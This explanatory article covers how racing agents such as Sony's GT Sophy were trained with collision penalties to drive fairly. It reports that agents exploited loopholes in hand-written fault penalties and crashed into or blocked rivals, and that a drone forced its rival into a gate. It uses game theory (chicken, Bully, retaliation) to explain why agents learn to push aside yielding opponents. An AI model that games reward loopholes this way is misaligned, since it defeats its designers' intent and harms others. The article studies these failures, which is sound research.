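# Unfair and timid behaviour in competing agents trained with norm penalties

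## What went wrong when racing agents were taught fair play?

Software agents can learn to win races and games by practising against opponents. Many of these contests have norms, such as fair racing, which are rules of conduct that people recognise and judge in context but have not defined exactly. Developers can teach a norm with a norm penalty, a negative reward that the agent receives in training whenever it does something they take as a sign of breaking the norm. Some agents trained this way have still shoved rivals aside or fouled them in ways the penalty did not cover, while others have avoided contact so much that they stopped competing.

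The best documented case is Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that drives cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Sony AI developed it with Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. Between March and October 2021, successive versions drove too timidly, drove too roughly, lost a match partly because of hesitation, and finally beat four of the best human players in the world.

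### Learning from reward

GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* as learning through trial and error what to do in each situation to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, without being shown the correct move. For GT Sophy, the state included the car's own motion, the shape of the road for about the next six seconds of travel, and the position and speed of nearby cars. The actions were steering, accelerating and braking. The agent's policy maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward.

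More precisely, training tries to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Sony's researchers set γ at 0.9896 for GT Sophy, the agent they presented in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022). GT Sophy acted ten times a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

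A penalty is one more number in this sum, which has no term for fairness itself. If a shove incurs a 5-point penalty but gains track position worth 8 points, the policy that shoves scores higher than the policy that holds back, and training will tend to favour it.

GT Sophy earned most of its reward for progress along the track and lost some for leaving the course, hitting walls and losing grip. Within a day or two of training, it lapped faster than 95 per cent of the human players in the team's reference data. But when it was behind a quick opponent, it learned to follow rather than race, because following earned reward for progress without risking a crash. The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. This gave the agent a reason to overtake and defend, and the collision penalties had to keep both fair.

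An agent that learns to compete needs opponents. They often come from self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Wurman and colleagues found plain self-play inadequate for racing, since a human may brake for a corner slightly earlier than a copy of the agent would. They used a mixture of older agents and the game's built-in drivers as training opponents. The term "training opponents" covers all the opponents an agent meets in training and how often it meets each.

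### Why racing puts norms to the test

Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Scientific American in 2022 that the rules of most games protect players from each other. In racing, cars often run within inches of each other, and drivers depend on a refined etiquette. A small bump at the wrong moment can make a driver lose control.

Contact is not an offence in itself. Drivers accept a small amount of unintentional contact, and no driver can rule it out. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) explains that the car ahead may brake a fraction of a second before the driver behind expects it to, leaving no time to avoid a collision. A driver who always gives way to escape that risk will never win. Defending a position also takes some blocking, but blocking is unfair when it makes a pass impossible or invites a crash.

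Stewards, the human officials of a race, decide which driving is unfair. They review incidents as they happen and consider circumstances such as how contact affected the cars involved. In Gran Turismo, a penalized driver must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty has run out.

Real motor sport shows that much of fair play is hard to define exactly. The FIA's *Formula 1 Driving Standards Guidelines* (2025), which the sport's governing body issued after drivers asked for clarity, carry a notice in capitals that they are guidelines, not regulations. A driver overtaking on the inside of a corner has a right to room if the car's front axle is at least alongside the other car's mirror before and at the apex, the innermost point of the turn. But the driver must also have kept full control, must not have "dived in", and must have taken what the stewards consider a reasonable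 racing line. The stewards then look at how the whole situation developed, including what each driver could reasonably "see, know, or anticipate". A program can measure an axle's position much more easily than it can judge what a driver could have anticipated.

GT Sophy's developers had far less information about collisions than a race steward has. The game signalled when two cars touched, but not who was to blame. Sony AI considered training a second program to assign fault, but had too few labelled collisions to do it. That left an any-collision penalty, which applies to every contact, whoever caused it, and a fault-based penalty, which applies only to contacts that meet a written test for the agent being at fault.

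### From timid to reckless

Test races against people began in March 2021, according to Gran Turismo's project timeline. For its first tests against Polyphony Digital's best drivers, Sony AI used agents that were penalised for any collision. These agents were sometimes too cautious, braking around opponents or giving way when one approached. One cause was that the penalty applied even to crashes a steward would have blamed on the other driver, so staying away from other cars protected an agent's reward. This could have been disastrous in a real match, because opponents who noticed the habit could have bullied the agents off the road.

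The team switched to fault-based penalties and wrote the rules by hand, drawing on its limited data and conversations with stewards. Every version left a loophole that let agents break the norm without triggering the penalty, and the agents learned to exploit it during training. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers increasingly found the resulting policies much too aggressive.

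Just over a week before the first public match, the latest agents raced some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers again. They crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked far too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The feedback was that stewards would throw such agents out of the event for poor sportsmanship. Wurman put the discovery at two weeks before the match in an interview, Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, but Sony AI's technical account is more detailed. A later company history, Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), says the agents crashed into opponents "on purpose". The behaviour can be explained without intention, because training will reinforce contact if it clears the road and the penalty does not apply.

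In the remaining week, Sony AI went back to penalising every collision, this time lightly, and added heavier penalties for the worst kinds. It trained a new batch of agents and tested them to pick the best.

### Two matches

On 2 July 2021 in Tokyo, four copies of GT Sophy raced Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu on three tracks. First place earned ten points and last place one, with double points for the final race at the Circuit de la Sarthe. GT Sophy won the first two races, for a lead that works out at 40–38. The humans then finished first, second, fifth and seventh at Sarthe and won the match 86–70.

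Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that the agents had lost because they had gone from too aggressive to too timid. The race-by-race account in Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) supports much of this. On the last lap, one agent passed Yamanaka for second place. Yamanaka challenged it on the next straight and, according to the logs, the agent braked and let him through. The agents also slowed down when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead, much too far away to be a danger. They had qualified with a lap nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans' best, yet they took until the final lap to close a gap of roughly one second.

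Spranger's summary still oversimplifies a little. One agent spun off and ruined its race because it switched mid-turn between a policy for driving alone and one for driving in traffic. The humans would still have won, 82–74, if the agent that famously yielded had kept second place ahead of Yamanaka and nothing else had changed. The slow pursuit probably hurt the agents' result more than the yielding did. Sony AI attributed the hesitation largely to training that had included few cars at that distance and no opponents able to fight back after a pass. The new collision penalties may have contributed, but the post-mortem does not list them as a cause.

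In the 111 days before the rematch, Sony AI merged the two policies into one with a deeper network, changed the practice situations and found better training opponents. On 21 October, with the same drivers, cars and tracks, GT Sophy finished first and second in every race and won 104–52. At Sarthe, the agent that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane (a tight sequence of bends), slid off the course and dropped to last, but recovered to win. It took the lead from Yamanaka close to the spot where the July agent had given way, holding its line with the two cars almost wheel to wheel.

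The sanctions give a rough idea of how fairly each side drove. Over the whole July event, the agents incurred two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans one collision infraction. For October, Wurman and colleagues give the count for Sarthe, the race with the most incidents, where the agents received two penalties for excessive contact and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The two counts cover different numbers of races, and with four cars on each side and so few incidents, they cannot show whether the agents became fairer between the two matches. They show that agents whose predecessors faced expulsion could now finish a match with only a few ordinary sanctions, although the agents drew more penalties than the humans in both counts.

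According to Sony AI's retrospective, by July 2026 GT Sophy was a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7, could drive well over 500 car models, and served as a platform for research on questions such as whether language models can write reward functions. Version 3.0 arrived in December 2025 in a paid add-on. A free update due on 10 December 2026 will add support for more tracks in that version, according to Multiplayer.it's *La seconda parte di Spec IV di Gran Turismo 7* (2026).

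### Three ways to fail

Three failures appear in this history or in closely related cases. First, an agent may push aside rivals that yield, meaning that they give up space or position to avoid contact. If closing in on another car reliably makes it move over, driving at a gap before it exists works well until the agent meets a driver who stays put. Second, an agent may commit fouls that the penalty's definition misses, such as blocking or bumping in a way that a steward would punish. The third failure, seen in the first test races, is passivity, where the agent avoids rivals or gives way so often that it no longer competes.

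The July agents were both timid and unfair in the same event. They braked for a rival who was trying to pass, but they also had more collision infractions than the humans did. Making them bolder or gentler overall would have addressed one problem and risked worsening the other.

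## How is fair play turned into a penalty an agent can learn from?

Stewards judge a collision by who caused it and how it affected the cars involved. GT Sophy's developers could not use either judgement in the agent's reward, so they had to build a measure of fair driving from the game's contact flag, which signals that two cars have touched, and from the cars' positions, velocities and accelerations.

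The reward also had to be immediate. The training program calculated it every tenth of a second by comparing the state of the race at the start and end of that interval. A tap that unsettles a rival's car may cause a spin a second later, ten rewards after the contact. A steward can wait to see what happens, but Wurman and colleagues had to write penalties that depended on the situation at the moment of contact.

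### Rewards for position

The 2021 reward was a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Each term R measures one thing, such as progress or contact, and its weight w sets how much it counts. The team tuned a separate set of weights by hand for each of the three tracks. Two rewards for position and three penalties for collisions relate to fair play.

The reward for course progress was:

progress = l′ − l

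Here l is the car's distance in metres along the track's centre line at the start of the interval, and l′ is its distance at the end. A car travelling at 180 km/h covers 5 metres in a tenth of a second, so it earns a reward of 5 before weighting. The team cancelled this reward while the car was off course, to reduce the incentive to cut corners.

The passing reward depended on the gap to each nearby opponent:

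passing = Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′) × nearᵢ

The symbol Σᵢ means a sum over all opponents. The term dᵢ is the distance along the centre line from the agent to opponent i, and is positive when the opponent is ahead. The factor nearᵢ is 1 if the opponent was no more than 20 metres behind or 40 metres ahead at the start or end of the interval, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent starts 10 metres behind a rival and finishes 10 metres in front. The distance d falls from 10 to −10, so the passing rewards add up to 20, ignoring the discount for later rewards. If the rival then regains its 10-metre lead, the agent loses 20, so two cars cannot collect reward by repeatedly swapping places.

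### Penalties for contact

The any-collision penalty applies in every interval in which the agent is in contact with another car:

any-collision penalty = −maxᵢ cᵢ

The value cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in contact with opponent i and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the largest value, touching two cars at once brings the same penalty as touching one. A long scrape brings a larger total penalty than a tap if the contact flag stays on for several intervals.

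The rear-end penalty applies when the agent touches a car that is further along the track:

rear-end penalty = −Σᵢ cᵢ × aheadᵢ × ‖v − vᵢ‖²

The factor aheadᵢ is 1 if the opponent is in front and 0 otherwise. The velocities of the agent and the opponent are v and vᵢ, so ‖v − vᵢ‖ is their relative speed. Wurman and colleagues added this penalty because running into the back of a car was one of the more common ways to make a rival lose control and to earn a sanction from the stewards. The formula does not test which parts of the cars touched, so sideways contact with a car half a length ahead also counts.

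Squaring the speed makes the penalty for fast hits very large. These large penalties destabilised the training of the network that estimates future reward, so the team had to limit how far any one update could change that network.

At the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, the team added an unsporting-collision penalty:

unsporting-collision penalty = −maxᵢ uᵢ

On a straight, uᵢ is 1 if the agent hits opponent i from behind or sideswipes it. In a curve, uᵢ is 1 for any collision with that opponent unless the opponent ran into the back of the agent. In all other cases it is 0. In curves, the agent is presumed to be at fault, so it would be penalised even if a rival turned in too early and hit the agent's side.

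The unsporting-collision and rear-end penalties are both fault-based, although the rear-end test only compares positions. According to Sony AI, the small any-collision penalty closed the loopholes that fault tests had left. The two fault-based penalties let the team punish clear fouls more heavily without raising the any-collision penalty, which at Sarthe had made the agents very timid.

### The same hit at two speeds

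If GT Sophy runs into the back of a car on a straight at Sarthe, all three penalties apply. The values below are for one interval of contact, before weighting, with relative speed converted to metres per second.

| Penalty | Hit at 5 km/h | Hit at 20 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any-collision | −1 | −1 |
| Rear-end | −1.9 | −30.9 |
| Unsporting-collision | −1 | −1 |

The second hit is four times as fast, so the rear-end penalty is sixteen times as large. The other two penalties do not change. The unsporting-collision penalty would not apply on either of the other tracks.

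Suppose a rival runs into the back of GT Sophy at 20 km/h. The rear-end penalty is zero because the rival is behind, and the unsporting-collision penalty is zero because GT Sophy did not hit or sideswipe anyone. The any-collision penalty still applies, so GT Sophy's total penalty is 1 before weighting.

None of the three formulas measures the consequences of contact. A 5 km/h nudge mid-corner can spin a car, while a harder knock on a straight may leave both drivers in control. The rear-end penalty is still larger for the harder knock, because it uses relative speed as a substitute for harm.

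The passing reward can reward the agent for harming a rival. When a rival spins and loses ground, the agent earns reward for the growing gap until the rival is about 20 metres behind. The collision penalties have to outweigh that gain.

### How much each term counts

Whether they outweigh it depends on the weights. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, describe a related agent that drives from camera images. Its reward gave progress a weight of 1.0 and passing a weight of 3.0. Any contact with another car brought a fixed penalty of 6.0, plus 0.5 times the square of the speed difference. The speed-based penalty did not depend on which car was in front.

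With these weights, the fixed penalty cancels the passing reward for two metres. If the speeds are in metres per second, the squared term adds about 1 for a hit at 5 km/h and about 15 for a hit at 20 km/h. The total penalty only triples, from about 7 to about 21, because the fixed penalty makes up most of the total for a gentle hit.

The choice of weights can considerably change how much passing reward a collision cancels. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a study of how to tune rewards and learn them from human preferences, lists default Gran Turismo 7 weights of 0.5 for both passing and the speed-based collision penalty. With these weights and the same assumption about units, a 20 km/h hit cancels about 31 metres of passing reward, compared with about 5 metres with the weights that Lee and colleagues used.

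The study also derived weights from human judgements. Experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked them in small groups from most aggressive to most timid, and a program searched for weights that would reproduce the rankings. For aggressive driving, the study's own method gave passing a weight of about 2.8 and collisions 0.1 or less. For timid driving, it gave passing no weight and collisions between 2.2 and 4.9. The aggressive weights matched about 88 per cent of the experts' comparisons, but the timid weights fitted much less well. The passing and collision terms seem to capture much of what people recognise as aggression but less of what they recognise as timidity.

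Human judgement also shaped the 2021 weights. The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight chicane and often bumped into each other. Wurman and colleagues tried many variations of the reward to find one that their test drivers would accept without the agent losing too many places. In the October match, GT Sophy used a policy that started well for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

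### The reward in 2025

Four years later, GT Sophy's reward still combined the two approaches. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward's components as of November 2025. One is a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". If the test finds the agent at fault, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities. Another is a constant penalty for any collision with another car.

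The rest of the list covers progress, passing, leaving the course, hitting walls and jerky steering. It has no separate unsporting-collision penalty. The speed-based penalty now depends on a more elaborate test of fault than the 2021 version, which only checked which car was ahead. Sony's developers still kept the constant penalty, which penalises contact even when the fault test misses a foul.

Ma and colleagues also asked a language model to write reward functions from a description of the desired driving, and analysed 200 of them. All 200 discouraged collisions in some way, and 59 per cent included a reward for overtaking without a collision. This makes the reward conditional on fairness, so an agent that barges past doesn't receive it. It would remove much of the incentive to barge only if no other term rewarded the position gained, and it would do little about unfair blocking, where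 the agent is trying to prevent a pass.

### Penalising closeness before contact

A proximity penalty applies when an agent comes too near a rival, even if they never touch. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train racing drones that flew at up to 22 metres per second. Their reward for each step was:

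r = progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + ranking reward

Progress is the reduction in distance to the next gate, in metres. The rotation penalty discourages abrupt turning, and the ranking reward gives a little more to drones that are further ahead. In a four-drone race, the leader earns 0.01 per step and the last drone 0.0025.

The proximity penalty is zero unless the nearest opponent is less than 20 centimetres away. Within that distance it is:

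proximity penalty = (0.01‖v‖ + 1) × exp(−7d̃), where d̃ = (d − 0.1) / 0.1

Here d is the distance to the nearest opponent in metres, and ‖v‖ is the drone's own speed in metres per second. The 0.1 is the collision radius in metres, which the researchers matched to the size of the drone. The rescaled distance d̃ is 1 at 0.2 metres and 0 at 0.1 metres, where the drones collide.

The exponential makes the penalty rise steeply as drones get closer. For a drone flying at 20 metres per second, the penalty is about 0.001 at 20 centimetres, 0.04 at 15 centimetres, 0.3 at 12 centimetres and 1.2 at the point of collision. At 50 decisions a second, a drone flying straight towards a gate at that speed receives a progress reward of 0.4 per step. The proximity penalty exceeds this reward only when the drones are less than about 12 centimetres apart, so a drone can fly quite close to a rival with almost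 no penalty.

A collision between drones brings a separate penalty of 0.01‖v‖ + 1, which is also 1.2 at 20 metres per second. The drone could earn that back in three steps of fast flying, but 90 per cent of collisions during training ended the episode, so the drone could earn no more reward in it. GT Sophy's basic practice races, by contrast, ran for a fixed 150 seconds, so a crash did not add to its collision penalties by ending the race.

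The drone penalty depends on proximity, so an agent can learn from it before making contact. The penalty differs between a pass at 11 centimetres and one at 19, whereas a collision penalty gives no direct signal for either. But the proximity penalty applies regardless of blame. A drone that holds its line is penalised when a rival cuts across it, just as GT Sophy receives the any-collision penalty when a rival hits it from behind.

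Geles and colleagues wanted to prevent crashes, and who is to blame matters less for that purpose. In car racing, a proximity penalty would also discourage the fair wheel-to-wheel driving that the sport depends on, unless the penalised area were very small. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Sony researchers Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) make the size of this area adjustable. Their Gran Turismo 7 agent has two settings that define the penalised area around each opponent. It trains with many values of these settings and receives the current values as input, so a user can make it appear more or less aggressive without retraining it. The user, rather than the designer of the reward, then decides how much room the agent should leave.

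## Why does an agent learn to push aside rivals that give way?

Wurman and colleagues gave GT Sophy an any-collision penalty partly to discourage it from pushing cars off the road, but an agent can push a rival aside without touching it. If the agent steers towards a rival and the rival moves over in time, the agent gains ground, collects the passing reward and incurs no penalty. A rival with the same reward function loses as much passing reward as the agent gains, and may lose more if it leaves the course.

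Whether pushing increases an agent's long-run reward depends on how often its rivals stand firm. Opponents that also receive a contact penalty during training have a good reason to move. If they move reliably enough, the agent can take space from them by threatening a collision.

### A game of chicken

Game theorists model this kind of contest as the game of chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve is the "chicken", but if neither swerves, they crash.

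The version below uses invented payoffs for illustration and does not describe any real agent's reward. Two cars compete for the same piece of track, and each can either push or yield. V is the value of the position. C is what each car loses in a collision, including any penalty and the lost time.

| | Rival yields | Rival pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pushes** | Agent gets V, rival gets −V | Each gets −C |
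| **Agent yields** | Each gets 0 | Agent gets −V, rival gets V |

Let p be the probability that the rival pushes. The agent's average payoffs are:

push = (1 − p)V − pC

yield = −pV

The expected reward for pushing minus that for yielding is V − pC, where p is the probability that the rival pushes. Pushing therefore gives a higher expected reward when p is less than V/C. If V is 1 and C is 10, the agent does better by pushing against any rival that pushes less than 10 per cent of the time.

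| How often the rival pushes | Agent's average payoff from pushing | Agent's average payoff from yielding |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.5 |

Against the first rival, an agent that always pushes crashes in about one encounter out of 20. It loses 10 points in the crash but gains 19 from the 19 successful pushes. Against the second rival, both pushing and yielding lose points on average, but yielding loses far fewer.

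The threshold V/C can be much higher than 10 per cent. With the weights that Lee and colleagues used, gaining five metres on a rival earns 15 points of passing reward, while one interval of contact at 20 km/h brings a penalty of about 21 points. On those two terms alone, pushing would be the better choice unless the rival stood firm about 70 per cent of the time. A real crash usually loses the agent more points than this, since contact can last for several intervals and slow both cars.

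If C is smaller than V, pushing earns more reward than yielding against every rival, even one that never yields. A loophole can make C this small by removing the penalty from it. Sony AI traced the shoving that testers saw shortly before the July 2021 match to loopholes, so yielding opponents may not have been the cause.

### How one side comes to yield every time

The rival may be learning too. Suppose V is 1 and C is 10, and the agent pushes in 12 per cent of encounters and the rival in 8 per cent. The agent does better by pushing more, because the rival's rate is below the 10 per cent threshold, and the rival does better by pushing less, because the agent's rate is above it. Each change gives the other side more reason to continue, until the agent always pushes and the rival always yields.

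This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The agent gets 1 and would get 0 if it yielded, while the rival gets −1 and would get −10 if it pushed. The same outcome with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both sides push 10 per cent of the time, but simple learners tend to drift away from it because small differences between them grow.

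A larger collision penalty, C, can make rivals easier to push aside. A pusher whose rival always yields never collides, so it never incurs the penalty. Raising C from 10 to 100 therefore leaves the pusher's payoff at 1, but makes the penalty for a rival that stands firm against a push ten times as large. It also lowers the frequency of pushes above which the rival does better to yield, from 10 per cent of encounters to 1 per cent. A rival that faces a push in 2 per cent of encounters would do better to push at the lower penalty and yield at the higher one.

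This effect has a limit, because rivals sometimes fail to yield when they make mistakes or try out random actions while learning. If a rival fails to yield 5 per cent of the time, pushing earns an average of 0.45 when C is 10 but loses 4.05 when C is 100. A large enough penalty can therefore deter pushing, as long as the agent meets enough rivals that don't yield.

Learning agents settle into these roles in experiments. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), one of two simple learners comes to always push and the other to always yield. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Rachum, Nakar and colleagues found the same pattern in larger groups. They trained 300 groups of six agents on the game of chicken, pairing the agents at random in each episode. Each agent observed only which opponent it faced. When one agent pushed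 and the other yielded, the pusher gained 5 and the yielder lost 2. When both pushed, each lost 10. With these payoffs, pushing earns more than yielding against an opponent that pushes less than about 38 per cent of the time.

The groups developed pecking orders, in which one agent in each pair usually pushed and the other usually yielded. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, but the 300 groups produced 248 different orders, so an agent's place seems to have depended largely on chance. Once an order had formed, it was self-enforcing, because when an agent pushed against a higher-ranking opponent, the opponent usually pushed too and both lost 10.

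New agents could also learn an existing dominance order from experienced ones. When Rachum and colleagues put two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, the order among the newcomers typically matched about 80 per cent of the original one. A new racing agent might similarly learn habits of pushing and yielding from a pool of older training opponents.

The comparison with racing is imperfect, however. The roles became weaker when Rachum and colleagues added noise to the agents' information about which opponent they faced. GT Sophy observed how nearby cars moved, but not which driver or policy controlled them, so it could not have learned to yield to one particular opponent and push another unless it could tell them apart by their driving.

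Roles can depend on the situation instead. Copies of an agent share one policy, but that policy might make an agent push when it is on the inside of a corner and yield on the outside. Two copies would then pass through the corner without touching, and training would give neither a reason to change. The agent on the inside would have learned to rely on its rival giving way.

### The "Bully" strategy

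A player can also exploit an opponent's ability to learn. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, defined a strategy that they named Bully. For each action it could take, Bully works out the opponent's best reply. It then chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff after that reply, and repeats this action in every round. In symbols, Bully plays:

i* = argmaxᵢ M₁(i, jᵢ*), where jᵢ* = argmaxⱼ M₂(i, j)

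M₁ and M₂ are the payoffs of Bully and its opponent, i is Bully's action, j is the opponent's, and "argmax" means the action that gives the largest value. In the illustrative game, if Bully pushes, the opponent's best reply is to yield, which gives Bully V. If Bully yields, the opponent's best reply is to push, which gives Bully −V. Bully therefore always pushes.

Littman and Stone tested Bully in a milder game of chicken. Two yielding players got 3 each, a player who pushed while the other yielded got 3.5 and left the yielder with 1.5, and two pushing players got 1 each. The opponents were simple reinforcement learners that estimated the value of each action from experience. They usually chose the action with the higher estimate, but acted at random a tenth of the time. One type remembered its own previous action, while the other had no memory. Each test ran for 30,000 rounds, and Littman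 and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds and over 100 repetitions.

Bully averaged about 3.37 against both types of learner, close to the maximum of 3.5. It fell short because half of the learners' random actions were pushes, which led to collisions. The learners gave way even though yielding earned them only half a point more than colliding. Their average works out to about 1.5, half of what they would have received if both players had yielded.

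Learning in chicken often, but not always, leads to fixed roles. When two learners without memory played each other, they averaged about 2.45, and results varied widely between repetitions because chance determined which one became the pusher. Two learners with memory averaged 2.87, close to the payoff when both yield. They yielded to each other for a while, then one tried pushing and gained from it until the other adapted, and both went back to yielding.

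GT Sophy had no built-in rule for predicting how a rival would adapt, but it didn't need one to learn to push. An agent can learn to push by trial and error when its training opponents already yield. If an opponent, such as an older agent, has stopped learning and its policy is to yield, it will keep yielding however often the learning agent pushes.

Some researchers treat exploiting such an opponent as a skill. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for interacting agents, includes a version of the game of chicken in which the partner commits strongly to one strategy. To score highly, the agent has to identify its partner's strategy and do the opposite, so it must push a partner that yields.

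Littman and Stone observe that chicken gives players an incentive to "act stupid". A player that appears unable to back down makes its opponent choose between yielding and crashing. Game theorists compare this to a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The strategy depends on the other side giving way, so two Bullies would collide in every round. More sophisticated learners can have the same problem. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) notes that algorithms that try to influence how their opponents learn can produce catastrophic results in chicken when they play against copies of themselves.

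### Rewards for being ahead

In chicken, a collision harms both players. In a race, one driver may be able to force another into a crash without suffering any harm. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones against each other with a reward that depended mainly on being ahead. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing it behind its rival. The first drone to complete a lap received another 50.

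The penalties were small compared with the extra 5 points for leading through a gate. A drone lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race and 0.1 points for each time step of other contact, so it would take 50 steps of contact to cancel out the extra 5 points. A crash also took away the chance to earn later rewards, but only for the drone that crashed, even if the other drone had caused it.

In one real-world race, a drone with a slight lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the gate's frame. The reward function had no term for blocking and no penalty for causing a rival's crash. But it gave the leader an incentive to eliminate its rival, since a drone without a competitor can collect the full gate and lap rewards.

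On one simulated track, Pasumarti and colleagues found that their agent reached a top speed of 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 8.7 against one that had crashed. They interpreted the slower flight as avoiding unnecessary risk once the rewards were secure. In the real world, the drone also took a safer line through the gate when its opponent had crashed. The wide line was therefore probably a response to the rival rather than the drone's preferred route.

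The evidence for harmful blocking is one illustrated manoeuvre, with no count of how often it occurred. Pasumarti and colleagues present it as a sign of strategy, and their training included no norm against it. The blocked drone failed to move out of the way in time, so this is not a clear case of an agent exploiting a rival that yields. The manoeuvre does show that rewarding an agent for being ahead can lead it to block and harm a competitor, even without a reward for blocking.

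*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents can learn to interfere with each other even when they can't steer. Each agent does the job of a team's race strategists, deciding how much fuel and battery energy to use on each lap, when to make a pit stop and which tyres to fit. These choices can still hold up a rival, because at the simulated Bahrain circuit a car loses time when it follows closely behind another.

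Fieni and colleagues decided against a reward given only for winning. They write that such a reward makes training unstable, gives the agents too little feedback and encourages them to focus mainly on interfering with one another. They offer this as an explanation for their choice of reward and report no measurements of the interference.

Their alternative rewards an agent on every lap according to its time gap to the rival, with a bonus for winning. The frequent feedback may make it easier for the agent to learn to improve its own pace, but the agent still has a reason to interfere, because slowing the rival by a second raises the reward as much as going a second faster.

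### People bullied a car that always backed off

People can also learn to exploit a yielding opponent. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, using an online game about a one-lane bridge. A participant drove one car, and a program controlled a virtual self-driving car approaching from the other side. Each car could move forward, stay in place or reverse. One car started noticeably closer to the bridge and had the right of way.

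The participants were people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each played 20 rounds and started closer than the other car in half of them. A round paid 13 cents, minus 1 cent for every two seconds the participant took to cross, so waiting for the other car cost money.

Cooper and colleagues assigned 18 people to a control group, where the self-driving car followed the right of way but always backed off to avoid a collision. They counted a round as bullying if the participant forced the car off the bridge when it had the right of way and then finished first, or if the participant blocked the car until the 26-second time limit ran out.

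Another 37 people faced a car that could retaliate. It began with the same cautious behaviour. If the participant bullied it, it backed off, but in the next round it took the bridge and drove slowly enough to limit the participant's pay for that round to 2 cents. If the participant then behaved fairly, the car became cautious again.

This resembles another of Littman and Stone's strategies, Godfather, which cooperates until its opponent breaks the pattern and then punishes that opponent. In their chicken experiment, Godfather averaged 2.95 against the learner with memory, less than Bully but close to the payoff each player gets when both yield. Unlike two Bullies, which would collide, two Godfathers would cooperate with each other.

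Cooper and colleagues wanted a punishment that cost the self-driving car as little as possible. They named their solution a Stackelberg punishment:

maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

Here π_A is the car's strategy and M(π_A) is the human driver's best reply to it. V_A and V_B are the payoffs of the car and the driver, and θ is the most that the driver may earn. The formula selects the car's best strategy among those that keep the driver's payoff within θ. Without this limit, the car's best strategy in this game is to cross first every time, which is the Bully strategy. The harshest punishment would be to block the driver indefinitely. With θ set at 2 cents, the car blocks the driver for 18 seconds and then finishes crossing.

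The retaliation cost participants more than they could gain by bullying. In the simplified game the researchers used to calculate the strategy, a driver could earn about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second. A bully therefore gained about 2 cents in one round and lost at least 8 in the next.

| | Car always backed off | Car retaliated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied at least once | 16 | 31 |
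| Bullied only once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |
| Described their own driving as fair | 32% | 73% |
| Described the car's driving as fair | 91% | 85% |

All 16 control participants who bullied the car did so again. Of the 31 who experienced retaliation, 14 never bullied it again, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0016). The other 17 did try again, but most stopped within a few rounds. One participant wrote that the gains were "quickly lost in the next round".

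The fairness ratings suggest that many control participants knew they were taking advantage of the car. Only 32 per cent described their own driving as fair, while 91 per cent called the car's driving fair. In the group where the car retaliated, 73 per cent described their own driving as fair, a significantly higher share. The car's ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so the participants seem to have accepted its retaliation as reasonable. However, the control group's percentages do not match any whole number out of 18 people, so the ratings may come from a slightly different set of respondents.

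The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from retaliation alone. The self-driving car honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout the round in which it retaliated. In the control group, it neither honked nor retaliated. Cooper and colleagues found informally that people did not understand the car's behaviour without the horn. The participants' comments suggest that the lost money mattered most to them, but confirming this would require testing the horn separately.

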